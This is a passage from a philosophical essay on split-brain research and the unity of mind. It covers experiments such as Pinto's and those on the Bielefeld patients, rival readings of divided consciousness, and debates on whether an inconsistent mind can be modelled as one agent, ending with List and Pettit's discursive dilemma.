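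An observer could also assume that people's calm judgements about their own choices are usually right. If Ruth says before the temptation that she wants to wait for the $100, says afterwards that she wanted to wait, and pays to put the $50 out of reach next time, the observer has good reason to call taking the $50 a mistake. If she plans to wait but never regrets taking the $50, and turns down a free chance to commit herself to waiting, he should take the plan less seriously.

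## What split-brain patients show about the unity of a mind

It seems natural to assume that Ruth is one person, however inconsistent her beliefs and preferences are. Some philosophers and neuroscientists doubt that the same is true of split-brain patients, who have had surgery to cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Experiments on these patients bear mostly on two of the claims in the idea of a unified agent: that a mind has one centre, and that a person's reports represent the whole mind.

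### The operation and the crossed wiring

The corpus callosum is the largest bundle of fibres connecting the brain's left and right hemispheres. Surgeons first cut it in people in the late 1930s to stop epileptic seizures spreading from one hemisphere to the other, though the operation is now rare. In some patients they also cut smaller connections nearby, but they left the brainstem intact.

Split-brain surgery has surprisingly little effect on everyday life. Bayne (2008) points out in *The Unity of Consciousness and the Split-Brain Syndrome* that patients can drive and hold down jobs. Early researchers couldn't find anything wrong with them. To find a difference, experimenters have to get information to only one hemisphere, which the brain's wiring makes possible.

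| | Left hemisphere | Right hemisphere |
|---|---|---|
| Receives vision from | The right of where the person is looking | The left of where the person is looking |
| Receives touch from | The right hand | The left hand |
| Mainly controls | The right hand | The left hand |
| Controls speech | In most people | In few people |

The division is between the two sides of the visual field, not between the two eyes. Experimenters therefore ask the patient to stare at one point and flash a picture to one side of it, too briefly for her to move her eyes to it. Outside the laboratory people look around constantly, so both hemispheres soon receive much the same information.

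### One trial with two words

Suppose a split-brain patient stares at the middle of a screen while "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. "Dog" reaches her left hemisphere, which controls speech, so she says that she saw "dog". "Hot" reaches her right hemisphere, and if the experimenter asks her to use her left hand to draw what she saw, she draws a fire. Patients in this trial never combine the words and report a hot dog. Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) use the trial to illustrate what the surgery does in *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*.

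In *Unifying control over the body*, Volz, Hillyard and colleagues describe how one patient, J.W., drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, both with his left hand. They think the dog came from his left hemisphere, because each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side.

When J.W. saw "bow" and "arrow" on opposite sides of his visual field, his left hand drew a bow and arrow. This doesn't show that he combined the two ideas, because two hemispheres taking turns with the pencil would produce the same picture. Words like "hot" and "dog" make a better test, because drawing each one separately wouldn't produce a sausage in a bun.

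Both words affected what J.W. did, but he couldn't use them together, so his experiences lacked access unity. Researchers call this kind of failure a disconnection syndrome. Patients do well when a task keeps information within one hemisphere and badly when the information has to cross to the other.

Other demonstrations look even more like two people in one body. After the word "Texas" appeared on his left, a patient known as Joe drew a cowboy hat with his left hand and had no idea why. Donald and Valerie MacKay showed Joe a digit on the left and had him guess it aloud while his left hand pointed up or down for higher or lower, and he eventually said the right number. But Joe may have known the digit all along and had trouble finding the word for it, in which case the game just helped him say it. De Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) mention this possibility in *Split-Brain*, a review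 by researchers on both sides of the dispute.

### The interpreter

Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", which makes up reasons for what the person does, including actions that the right hemisphere started. In the best-known example, he and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient a picture of a chicken claw on the right and a snowy scene on the left, then asked him to pick out related pictures. His right hand chose a chicken and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

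This case is clearer than most examples of confabulation in healthy people because the experimenters knew that the left hand had chosen the shovel to go with the snow. They also knew that the patient couldn't say so because the snowy scene had never reached the hemisphere that controls his speech.

Bekir and colleagues report a more recent example from a patient called TJ, who had to arrange coloured cubes to match a pattern. She copied five out of six patterns with her left hand, and the sixth was a mirror image of the right answer. She couldn't even put four cubes into a square with her right hand, which she normally prefers. After some effort, she said there was something wrong with her vision, although she had used the same eyes when her left hand succeeded.

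Bekir and colleagues suggest that the interpreter was responsible for this, though they call the observation anecdotal and stopped after two attempts with the right hand. TJ may instead have been making a reasonable guess. Anyone who suddenly couldn't copy a simple pattern might wonder about their eyesight, and it isn't confabulation if they present the explanation as a guess.

When researchers put an object in TJ's left hand, she insisted that she felt nothing. Yet when they touched a finger of that hand, she could point to the spot with the thumb of the same hand, so she hadn't lost feeling in it. "I feel nothing" may have accurately described the information available to her speech, but it was false of TJ as a whole. A report can therefore fail to describe the whole mind even if the speaker hasn't made anything up.

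### Divided perception and undivided consciousness

According to the textbook account, a split-brain patient can respond to things on her left only with her left hand, and to things on her right only with her right hand or in words. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues tested this on two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut. According to the University of Amsterdam, the patients watched a screen and indicated whether an object had appeared and where. In another test they had to name the object. They could respond to things anywhere in the visual field, with either hand or in words. Pinto concluded that each patient's perception was divided but that each was still only one conscious agent.

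The patients still couldn't compare something on the left with something on the right. De Haan and colleagues also describe one patient in the study who matched pictures with each other much better when they appeared on the left, but matched pictures with words much better when they appeared on the right. This was true whether the patient answered with the left hand, the right hand or speech, which would be odd if the patient's head contained two agents, each with its own hand.

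Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that the hemispheres might be cueing each other through behaviour. If something appears on the left, for example, the right hemisphere might move the eyes or face slightly, and the left hemisphere could use that movement to work out where the thing is. They point out that a twitch can easily indicate a place but not whether the object there is a fork or a spoon. They read Pinto's results as showing that when one hemisphere saw an object and the other responded, the patient could report where it was but not what it was, as cross-cueing would predict.

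In an older study, a patient called L.B. could use cueing to say which number from 2 to 9 had appeared on his left. He took longer for larger numbers, and admitted that he counted silently until one of the numbers "stood out".

Cueing should work best when there are few possible answers. Picking out one of two numbers takes one bit of information, one of eight takes three bits, and one of a thousand objects takes about ten. When patients had to say which of two numbers had appeared, they took 200–300 milliseconds longer if it was on the left. If passing on one bit took that long, the hemispheres were exchanging three to five bits per second. Pinto estimated the rate at perhaps one bit per second.

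Pinto's group answered that when patients pointed to where something had been, crossing between the hemispheres didn't noticeably slow them down. Volz and colleagues offer several explanations. The patients had had years of practice. Perhaps the deep brain connections that the surgeons left intact carry rough information about location. Or no information had to cross, because either hemisphere can control either hand well enough to point. The last explanation can't account for spoken answers about things on the left. The times for those answers would test cueing better than the pointing times, but Pinto hadn't published them.

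The two sides also disagree about what the patients can do. In a talk summarised in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* (2026), Edward de Haan said that the patients recognised both what things were and where they were, well above chance, however they responded. This was also true when they were confident of their answers.

In a later study by Pinto's group, *Visual integration across fixation*, a patient failed to combine information from the two sides of the visual field automatically but could do so deliberately. The researchers concluded that conscious processing remains unified and only unconscious processing is divided. But a patient who had learned to cue himself would also do better when trying.

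### Four patients in Germany

Bekir and colleagues, a team that included Gazzaniga and Volz and so was not neutral, tested four patients at an epilepsy centre in Bielefeld. In three of them, the corpus callosum was completely cut. The fourth, BT, still had about a centimetre of the splenium, its rearmost part, which researchers usually associate with vision. The team expected BT to do well on visual tasks and badly on the others.

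In the touch test, the researchers blindfolded the patient and lightly touched a finger. The patient then used the touched hand to indicate that spot, or the other hand to indicate its own matching spot. The table gives correct answers out of total trials.

| Task | BT (partial cut) | NR | TJ | LJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating touch on the same hand | 10/10 | 7/8 | 26/26 | 3/4 |
| Locating touch across hands | 10/10 | 3/8 | 4/30 | 0/3 |
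| Counting fingers seen on the right | 4/4 | 4/5 | 3/3 | – |
| Counting fingers seen on the left | 4/4 | 2/5 | 0/3 | – |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5/5 | 5/5 | 6/6 | 4/5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4/5 | 3/5 | 0/1 | 1/5 |

TJ's results for touch are convincing. When she had to answer with the hand that the researchers had not touched, she got four out of 30 right, while guessing would have given her about seven or eight. With that many trials, her true success rate is very unlikely to have been much above 30%. She made no mistakes when she answered with the hand that they had touched.

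The other scores need more caution. LJ got none of the three trials across hands right, but someone who could do the task half the time would miss all three one time in eight. NR named three of the five objects in his left hand, which the researchers counted as chance, although they counted BT's four out of five as success. They also put the chance of guessing an object at 20%, because there were five objects. If NR didn't know which five they were, his chance would have been lower, and his three correct answers would be some evidence that information was crossing.

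BT's scores leave little doubt that he could locate touch across his hands, though a patient who was right 80% of the time would also get ten out of ten about one time in nine. He did equally well at arranging cubes and at making gestures on command with either hand. So the researchers' prediction held only for vision.

Bekir and colleagues first tested BT almost six years after his operation, and they think his brain may have reorganised itself around the remaining fibres by then. Some earlier patients who kept only the splenium failed certain tasks within months of surgery. But nobody tested BT that early, so he may never have had these problems. We also don't know what crosses his splenium, though Bekir and colleagues suggest it could be something more abstract than the sensation, such as the idea of a fork.

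They say that their patients with complete cuts showed no sign of the unified control that Pinto reported. That fairly describes the results for TJ's hands, but the visual tests differed from Pinto's. Saying how many fingers someone is holding up is harder than saying whether anything is there, and TJ might have managed the easier task. Michael Miller, a co-author, reported at the 2026 symposium that some of these patients had since done a computerised version of Pinto's task while the researchers tracked their eyes. He said the results showed no sign of unified control, but the published summary contains no scores.

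Time since surgery might explain part of the disagreement. TJ, LJ and NR were six months to three years past their operations, whereas Pinto's patients had had many years to adapt. The philosopher Elizabeth Schechter notes that one of the two dissociations typical of these patients tends to fade with time (paper summarised in the University of Maryland's *Lizzie in Philosophy and the Mind Sciences*, 2025). Researchers could test TJ again in ten years. If she had learned to locate touch across her hands, but did it more slowly than on the same hand, she would probably be using cues. If she was just as fast, her brain would more likely have found another route.

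### From divided information to divided experience

Even if no information about the words crosses between a patient's hemispheres, she may not have two separate streams of experience, because her right hemisphere might not support any experience at all. The neuroscientist John Eccles thought something like this, partly because that hemisphere usually can't produce speech. Bayne replies that small children can't describe their experiences either, and that the right hemisphere can handle tasks far more complex than those we usually attribute to unconscious processes. For example, it can match related pictures or remember a picture for later comparison.

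If both words are conscious, there is a straightforward argument that the experiences are not unified.

1. The patient experiences "hot" and experiences "dog" at the same time.
2. If these belonged to a single whole experience, she would experience "hot" and "dog" together.
3. She doesn't experience them together.
4. So they don't belong to a single whole experience.

One might reject the third step because people may experience more than they can report. George Sperling found that people who had glimpsed a display were aware of more than they could describe, and they told him so. But Bayne points out that split-brain patients don't report being aware of more than they can describe.

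Philosophers have interpreted these patients in several ways, and four of them give different accounts of the trial.

| Reading | What happens when the words appear |
|---|---|
| Two minds | One subject experiences "hot" and another experiences "dog" |
| No whole number of minds | The two words aren't experienced together, but each is experienced together with something else, such as a mood |
| One switching stream | One subject experiences only one word at a time |
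| Layers | One subject experiences both words, unified in some layers of experience but not in others |

### Two minds in one person

Schechter defends the first reading in *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains*. She thinks a split-brain patient is only one person but has two minds, each of which has experiences and acts on intentions. Godfrey-Smith, in his review of the book, picks out one of her better arguments. In some experiments, researchers showed pictures only to the right hemisphere, and the patient's left hand started writing with a finger on the back of the right hand, apparently to pass on the answer, so the researchers sometimes had to say "Don't write!"

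The writing seems to have had a purpose, because it was useful to the left hemisphere on the right hand and would not have been on the table. This is some evidence that it was not involuntary, unlike the movements of people with certain brain disorders who have a hand that acts against their wishes.

TJ's results also fit this reading, on which one subject could feel her left hand and point to the place, while the other controlled her speech and felt nothing. The reading explains less well how much patients combine information from the two sides. Most can't compare two shapes across the midline, but nearly all can tell whether two lines on opposite sides would meet if extended. They can also tell whether a dot on the left followed by another on the right looks like a single moving dot.

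A defender of the two-minds view can say that each mind has its own experience of the moving dot. Bayne objects that one subject can't have two experiences at once with exactly the same content. This isn't a problem for Schechter, because she thinks there are two subjects, and two people can see the same bus. Bayne's more serious objection is that even if both minds saw the same things, they would probably have different thoughts and priorities, so we should expect them to get in each other's way far more often than they seem to in patients' ordinary lives.

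### No whole number of minds

Thomas Nagel suggested in 1971 that there might be no whole number of minds in a split-brain patient. Michael Lockwood later developed a version of this idea called partial unity. On this view, a patient's experiences of the words "hot" and "dog" could each be unified with the same feeling of anxiety but not with each other.

Evidence from emotion seems to support the view that a split-brain patient has one mind. If a patient sees something distressing on her left, the mood usually affects what she says, although she can't say what she saw. Schechter replies that the feeling may have spread from one mind to the other, so that each has its own. Experiments on touch don't settle the question either. A patient called N.G. could match a pattern in her left hand with one she saw on her right, but not a pattern in her right hand with one on her left. That result might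 come from two minds with a few connections between them, but not from two completely separate ones.

Bayne's main objection is that partial unity may not make sense. He easily accepts that there is something it is like to be a bat, even though he can't imagine what, but he finds it hard to accept that there could be something it is like to experience "hot" with anxiety and "dog" with that same anxiety, but not all three together. Godfrey-Smith also finds partial unity hard to think about, but takes it seriously, partly because many animals have much less connection between the two sides of their brains than people do. The difficulty of picturing partial unity is not enough reason to reject the reading that best fits N.G.

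### One stream that switches

Bayne rejects the first step of the argument. He thinks the patient is conscious of "hot" or of "dog" but never both at once, because her consciousness switches rapidly between hemispheres as her attention moves.

His main evidence comes from Jerre Levy, who showed patients pictures that joined the left half of one face to the right half of another. When asked to name the face, patients usually went by the right half, but when asked to point to a matching face, they usually went by the left, whichever hand they used. They showed no sign of disagreement with either choice, such as a puzzled look. If a second mind had seen the other half, one would expect it to object occasionally. Levy eventually concluded that the unreported half had never reached consciousness.

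Bayne argues that patients might not notice these switches, because people with damaged brains often fail to notice gaps in their experience. He mentions a study of patients who ignored everything on their left, even in imagination. When asked to picture a square in Milan from one end, they left out the buildings on the left. When asked to picture it from the other end, they named those buildings and left out the ones they had just described, without noticing anything odd.

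The idea of a single stream of consciousness that switches between hemispheres can also explain TJ's reports. A question that needs a spoken answer might draw her attention to what her left hemisphere receives, so that she really feels nothing in her left hand at that moment. Her mistakes when responding with the hand that wasn't touched are harder to explain. If she consciously felt a touch on her left hand and then switched hemispheres to respond with her right, she should at least sometimes remember where the touch was. Bayne would have to say that the memory doesn't survive the switch, or that she switched before the touch and never felt it.

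Two experiments described by Volz and colleagues are a bigger problem for Bayne's view. In one, patients could remember two sequences of patterns at once, one on each side, which people with intact brains couldn't do. In the other, patients found a target among other shapes about twice as fast when the display was spread over both sides, while people with intact brains were no faster. Bayne could say that one hemisphere was working unconsciously each time, but he argued that the right hemisphere must be conscious because its tasks are too complex for unconscious processing, and remembering a sequence of patterns seems to be such a task.

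### Unity in some layers

*A layered unity model of split-brain consciousness* (2025) accepts that patients can consciously identify two things at once, one on each side, without being able to judge whether they are the same. It proposes that experience has layers, and that unity fails in local layers but survives in global ones. A patient might experience a single scene with something on each side of it, but not experience the two things as alike or different. The argument relies partly on how well these patients can still direct their attention.

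This fits Pinto's results well, because patients could say where things were across the whole visual field but couldn't compare them. It fits TJ's case less well. If the object in her left hand had been part of a global experience, she should have been aware of something there, and she said she wasn't. Perhaps she meant only that she couldn't tell what it was. De Haan and colleagues suspect that patients in some early experiments who said they saw "nothing" meant something similar. The researchers could test this by leaving her hand empty on half the trials and asking her only whether there is anything in it.

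### Evidence that might decide between them

De Haan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that there was too little evidence to establish whether consciousness divides. The results from the German patients don't settle the question either, because they show that information fails to cross between the hemispheres, which is consistent with all four readings.

The 2020 review suggests asking a patient to choose freely between four options by imagining something different for each, while a scanner reads the choice from each hemisphere separately. Over 40 trials, the two readings would match by chance about 10 times if they came from two independent agents, but should match nearly every time if they came from one. Ten matches would be strong evidence against a single mind. Forty would be less conclusive, because two minds with some remaining connections might influence each other, and a scanner wouldn't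 reveal any silent counting that helped them match.

Split-brain cases also bear on theories of consciousness. *An information integration theory of consciousness* (Tononi, 2004) predicts that cutting the corpus callosum leaves two conscious systems, because each hemisphere then integrates far more information by itself than it shares with the other. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely. It seems to imply two conscious systems as well, since each hemisphere has the structures needed to broadcast. Recurrent processing theory separates consciousness from the ability to report it, so a patient could have one mind whose contents she can't bring together.

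Christof Koch argued at the 2026 symposium that BT's case supports Tononi's theory, which implies that a mind should split suddenly once the surgeon has cut enough fibres. On that theory, BT's remaining fibres would be enough to prevent the split. His results fit this account, but they also fit any theory on which a centimetre of fibres can carry enough information. To test for a sudden change, researchers would need to compare patients with different amounts of splenium left.

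### Whether ordinary experience is unified

Split-brain surgery cuts connections between the hemispheres, so it probably isn't what makes each of them conscious. The iCog essay *Split brains and the compositional metaphysics of consciousness* proposes that both hemispheres are conscious in everyone, and that the connections between them normally make up one well-unified consciousness. Surgery would then reduce that unity without creating a new mind. It would be misleading to say that someone with an intact brain had two minds, even though both hemispheres would be conscious.

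Healthy people can behave a little like Levy's patients. In an experiment that Bayne mentions, A. D. Milner and J. J. Dunne showed them faces made of two different halves for a tenth of a second, with a white strip hiding the join. When people didn't notice the mismatch, they reported one complete face, which tended to match the right half if they answered in words and the left half if they answered with the left hand. So even with intact connections between the hemispheres, a person may not combine everything the two receive, at least in so short a time.

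*The Disunity of Consciousness in Everyday Experience* (Schwitzgebel, 2024) suggests that disunity may be the normal condition. When you drive a familiar route while thinking about philosophy, you see the road, feel the wheel and have your philosophical thoughts, but these may have little influence on one another. Schwitzgebel sees no good evidence for most philosophers' assumption that you experience all three together.

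Your experiences will probably seem unified whenever you check, but checking may be what unites them, just as opening a refrigerator turns on its light. Remembering the drive later doesn't help much either, since you may be combining in memory experiences that were separate when they happened.

Over a week, Schwitzgebel tried to catch himself off guard and notice whether his experience was unified, but he remained uncertain. He suggests using a random beeper. Descriptive experience sampling uses one, but Hurlburt's interviewers usually ask easier questions. Participants can often say whether they were talking to themselves. To say whether the words and the sight of the road belonged to one experience or two, they would have to judge how their experience is structured, and Schwitzgebel thinks people are especially unreliable about that.

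Schwitzgebel has made it harder to take the unity of ordinary experience for granted, but he hasn't shown that it fails. A driver's thoughts about philosophy and perceptions of the road may have little effect on each other and still belong to one experience. Schwitzgebel leans towards the view that unity comes in degrees, since the philosophy vanishes from the driver's mind if something goes wrong on the road.

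Even if he is right, the driver differs from TJ in an important way. The driver can usually compare what she was thinking with what she could see if a passenger asks her to, and she can act on both at once if she has to, which matters because she has only one body to control. TJ couldn't connect a touch on one hand with a movement of the other, even though the researchers asked her to do so 30 times.

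## When a mind can be treated as one agent

Magellan gives contradictory directions, many students chose one bet but put a higher price on another, and TJ said she felt nothing in a hand that could feel. Someone might conclude that it is a mistake to explain people as single agents:

1. Modelling a mind as one agent is right only if the mind has one consistent set of beliefs and aims, which its reports express.
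2. Human minds do not meet this condition.
3. So it is wrong to model a human mind as one agent.

Human minds are not perfectly consistent, but it is doubtful that a mind has to be perfectly consistent to be modelled as one agent. People don't usually require a model to fit perfectly. The map of the London Underground gets most distances wrong, and passengers still use it to get where they want to go. Several accounts of agency imply that a mind can count as one agent without being perfectly consistent, though they disagree about what makes it one.

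### Whether good predictions are enough

For Dennett, modelling a mind as one agent is right when the model predicts well. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) compares the intentional stance with two other ways of predicting things. A cook who leaves a pot on the burner relies on physics. Someone who sets an alarm clock relies on its design, and needn't know whether a spring or a battery drives it. The intentional stance is useful when neither method is practical.

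To use it on Ruth, an observer first decides to treat her as rational. He then works out what she ought to believe, mostly truths that matter to her and that she has had a chance to learn. She has read Daniel's sheets for years, so she should know roughly how often he is wrong. Next he works out what she ought to want, starting with things that nearly everyone wants, such as comfort, and adding whatever she thinks will help her get them. Finally, he predicts that she will do what best serves those wants, given those beliefs. He starts by assuming she is perfectly rational and relaxes that assumption when he has to. If he thinks she believes something false, he has to explain how she came to believe it.

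Almost anything looks rational if we choose its beliefs and desires to fit. Dennett's example is a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. With people, attributing beliefs and desires gives predictions that we could hardly get in any other way. Suppose we overhear a telephone call in which Mrs Gardner learns that someone is bringing the boss home to dinner within the hour, and asks them to pick up some wine. We can predict that a car will stop outside and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. Martians who could track every particle might predict the same thing, but only by calculating each turn and each touch of the brakes. Dennett argues that if they didn't also see beliefs and desires, they would miss a real pattern, since countless different movements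 could have led to the same result.

He concludes that a person believes something if the most predictive interpretation of her includes that belief. When people contradict or deceive themselves, he thinks this method stops giving clear answers, and there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. He compares this to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted. But such failures can be local. Even if Magellan has no definite belief about how two streets are laid out, we can still predict that he will go to the baker's when he wants bread.

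Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, objects to what he calls Dennett's "infatuation with idealized rationality". In the bat and ball problem, for example, a rational person ought to say that the ball costs 5p, but we can predict that most people will first think of 10p. Dennett can weaken his assumption of rationality to allow for this, but then the prediction comes from what we know about human mistakes, and very little of it from the idea of what people ought to believe.

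Stich also objects to treating beliefs as useful fictions. Dennett imagined two robots that do whatever a certain woman would do, one by copying her internal processes and the other by a quite different kind of computation. He thought we could predict either robot's actions equally well by attributing her beliefs to it. But he admitted that the second robot's delays and errors might not match hers, and psychologists often use delays and errors to find out how a mind works. Dennett ignored the internal processes because, if believing that snow is white had to be one particular brain state and people turned out to share no such state, then nobody would believe that snow is white.

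Stich's objections seem right about explanation, but they don't support the argument against the one-agent model. He wants to keep a version of Dennett's approach without assuming ideal rationality, and a model of one agent who makes typical human mistakes, such as hyperbolic discounting, is still a model of one agent.

### Whether beliefs have to be mostly consistent

Davidson, who argued that irrational minds must have parts, also thought that nobody could have beliefs unless those beliefs were broadly consistent. He asked how an interpreter could understand a stranger without a dictionary or any knowledge of his opinions. Suppose the stranger says the same word whenever it starts to rain. The word might mean "rain", or it might mean "sunshine" if he has very odd beliefs about the weather. The interpreter can't work out what he means without knowing what he believes, and vice versa. Davidson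 thought she could get started only by assuming that he is mostly right and mostly consistent.

Philosophers call this the principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into coherence (whether the stranger's beliefs fit together) and correspondence (whether they fit the world).

If Davidson is right, we can find a contradiction in someone's beliefs only if most of their other beliefs fit together. We say Magellan believes that two streets are parallel because he otherwise uses "parallel" sensibly, for example about railway tracks and shelves. If he also applied it to crossroads, we would conclude that he meant something else by the word. Charity therefore requires much less than the one consistent set of beliefs in the first premise.

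But Davidson may still be asking too much. He draws conclusions about what belief is from what an interpreter has to assume, and *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* questions the force of such arguments. A detective may need fingerprints to identify a burglar, but it doesn't follow that every burglar leaves them. Similarly, an interpreter may need to assume something to work out what people believe, even if it isn't true of everyone who has beliefs.

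McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, argued that if interpretation had to be charitable, nobody could raise the traditional worry that we might be wrong about the whole external world. Since people can raise it, he concluded that Davidson was mistaken to require charity. But this argument challenges only the requirement that most beliefs be true, because someone deceived by a demon about everything could still have beliefs that are consistent with each other.

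Gibson (2010), in *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, attacks the link with rationality more directly. He argues that we can conceive of modules, specialised parts of a mind, that are too irrational for the principle of charity to apply to them. Suppose one part of Tom's mind stored both whatever he feared about Leo and whatever would comfort him. It would soon contain "Leo takes drugs" and "Leo doesn't take drugs". If we knew how this part worked, we could tell what it contained without assuming that its contents were reasonable.

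This is a good reason to doubt that every part of a mind has to be rational. But the module may not believe anything, since a notebook can also contain contradictions without believing them. A person made up entirely of such modules would also be very hard to predict, whether we treated him as one agent or several.

### Whether one body makes one agent

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that a person consists of a brain, a body and a series of connected physical and mental events, with no deeper fact that makes these one person. Korsgaard replied in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989) that even if Parfit is right, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one agent.

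One reason a mind can be treated as one agent is that each person has only one body. If the two halves of your brain disagreed about what to do and each sent its own orders to your limbs, your body would try to do both things and succeed at neither. The halves would need some way to settle on one action.

Another reason comes from what it is like to decide. When Ruth chooses between rechecking and going home, she looks for a reason to act on one desire or the other, rather than just waiting to see which is stronger. In doing so, she regards herself as something distinct from her desires that chooses between them.

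Parfit compared a person to a nation, which is nothing more than its citizens living together in a certain way on its territory. Korsgaard thinks a state is a better comparison. Citizens become a state when they adopt a way of resolving conflicts and making decisions together. They can still disagree, and similarly a mind could be one agent without a consistent set of beliefs and aims.

Korsgaard thinks unity of consciousness requires only the kind of coordination that a split-brain patient's hemispheres can achieve by cueing each other. Two people who communicate can also act as one agent for a particular purpose, without sharing a single stream of experience.

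But sharing a body may only force the parts of a mind to take turns. J.W. drew a fire and then, with the same hand, drew a dog on top of it. He made the drawings one at a time, but not as parts of a single plan.

Korsgaard extends her argument from a single moment to a whole life. She says that careers and friendships take years, and that "you are one continuing person because you have one life to lead". Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, replies that a friendship can last a few months and a rewarding project a few weeks. Friendships and projects require some continuity in the people involved, but not one agent from youth to old age. He also points out that a present self can't help a later one in the hope of being repaid, since the later self can't do anything for a past one.

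Korsgaard agrees that talk of cooperation between successive selves is misleading. Even the most trivial action takes time, so anyone who chooses to do something already identifies with the person who will finish it. Anomaly accepts this, but doesn't see how it damages Parfit's view.

Anomaly seems right about whole lives. Ruth has to be the same agent for an hour or two to finish checking a sheet on Friday, but it matters much less whether she is the same agent as the woman who will retire from the firm in thirty years.

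It also matters who is treating Ruth as one agent. Korsgaard follows Kant in distinguishing the standpoint people take when choosing their actions from the one they take when explaining and predicting them. When Ruth makes a decision, she has to regard it as hers. Her manager, who only wants to predict what she will do, can doubt that she will stick to it.

### How a false self-model can be useful

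Thomas Metzinger argued in *Being No One* (2003) that there are no selves, only self-models. On his account, the brain models the whole organism, including its body, feelings and thoughts. The person doesn't experience this model as a model, so she seems to be in direct contact with a self. People with phantom limbs can feel an arm they no longer have because their self-models still include it.

A self-model doesn't need to be accurate to coordinate what a person does. Suppose every clock in Ruth's office is seven minutes slow. Meetings still work because everyone turns up at the same wrong time, and the error matters only when somebody has to catch a train. Ruth's belief that she trusts Daniel can guide what she says in meetings, what she tells new staff and whether she has lunch with him. These actions will be consistent with each other whether or not she trusts him. If she doesn't, the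 mistake will cause a problem when she plans her Thursdays and leaves no time to recheck his work.

In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity*, Dennett (1992) compares the self to a chair's centre of gravity. We can use the centre of gravity to work out whether the chair will fall over, even though it isn't one of the chair's atoms and has no colour or mass. He thinks a self is likewise the point around which the story of a person's life is organised, and that it would be a mistake to look for it in the brain.

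Dennett argues that a story doesn't need a real self to tell it, although Ishmael needed Melville. He imagines a machine that has no self but writes a novel beginning "Call me Gilbert". If the machine had wheels and a camera, and the novel followed the machine's adventures, it might print "Help me!" when somebody locked it in a cupboard. We would then find it useful to think about Gilbert, even though Gilbert was fictional.

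Dennett (2016), in *Artifactual selves*, says that a self in this sense is an abstraction, like the Equator, and not an illusion. In 1992 he wrote that people's modest unity of behaviour is "enhanced by an illusion of greater unity". The two claims are compatible, because a self can be a legitimate abstraction even if people seem more unified than they are.

The story can also change the person. If readers asked John Updike about the youth of his character Rabbit Angstrom, he would have to invent the details, and Rabbit would become more definite. Dennett thinks people do something similar when they answer questions about themselves. He imagines a customer who orders baked beans and has to say how many. The customer had no number in mind, but once he names one, he has a reason to want exactly that many. So a report may predict what someone does later because she tries to live up to it, even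 if it described nothing in her when she made it. For example, Ruth may stop checking the payroll because she has announced that she trusts Daniel with it.

In *The Self as a Center of Psychological Gravity*, Sebo (2013) argues that Dennett only partly realised the potential of comparing the self to a centre of gravity, and that we should think of a self as a centre of psychological gravity instead. A good reason to agree is that a chair's centre of gravity depends on all of its parts, including a lead weight hidden in one leg, whereas Ruth's story about herself leaves out whatever she hasn't noticed. If it leaves out her rechecking, anyone who relies on it will wrongly predict what she does every Thursday.

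Dennett can reply that observers also help to tell the story and may have noticed. But then Ruth's own account is only part of the evidence about her, and the predictions depend on her whole psychology, as Sebo suggests.

Dennett is also willing to say that a person has two selves if her behaviour makes much better sense as the work of two characters. He thinks this may be true of some people with multiple personalities, though he suspects that patients and their therapists invented many of the extra ones together.

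### How consistent members make an inconsistent group

Korsgaard's comparison with a state suggests that the parts of a mind could become one agent by adopting a way to settle their disagreements. This is harder than it sounds, even if every part is consistent. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three judges who have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and he broke it.

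| | Valid contract? | Did he break it? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the judges has reasoned wrongly. But a majority believes there was a contract, a majority believes the defendant broke it, and a majority believes he isn't liable. Together, these views contradict the law. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Each will agree only if they believe the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three vote against the plan, even though each condition has majority support.

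Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit proved that no procedure can guarantee complete, consistent and deductively closed group judgements if it meets three conditions:

- It works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- It treats all members alike.
- It decides every question in the same way, using only the votes on that question.

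A group can escape the problem by giving something up. The court has at least four options.

| Procedure | Result for the defendant | What the court gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the contract and the breach, then work out the verdict | Liable | Two of the three judges disagree with the verdict |
| Let one judge decide everything | Depends on the judge | The other judges have no say |
| Discuss the case until the judges' views line up | Depends on who changes their mind | The judges may never get there |
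| Accept only what more than two-thirds of the judges accept | No verdict | The court may be unable to decide |

Views line up if the judges can stand in a row so that, on every question, all the yes votes are at one end. The majority then always agrees with the middle judge, whose views are consistent. If Judge 2 came to think there had been no breach, the judges could stand in the order 2, 1, 3, and the court would adopt Judge 1's views.

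The two-thirds in the last row comes from the number of questions. With *k* questions, requiring more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of the votes prevents the group from contradicting itself. Here *k* is 3, so all three judges would have to agree, and they don't all agree on any of the questions.

This shows that we can't infer from a person's inconsistency that any part of her is inconsistent, though it doesn't show that minds contain voters.

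Decisions spread over time can cause the same trouble. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June, then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending. Ruth could make conflicting commitments on her own. Suppose she promises Daniel in January that she will stop rechecking his sheets, and promises the auditors in June that she will verify every figure she signs for. Each promise might seem sensible when she makes it, but she will have to break one when his next sheet arrives.

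### A committee in which everyone has a veto

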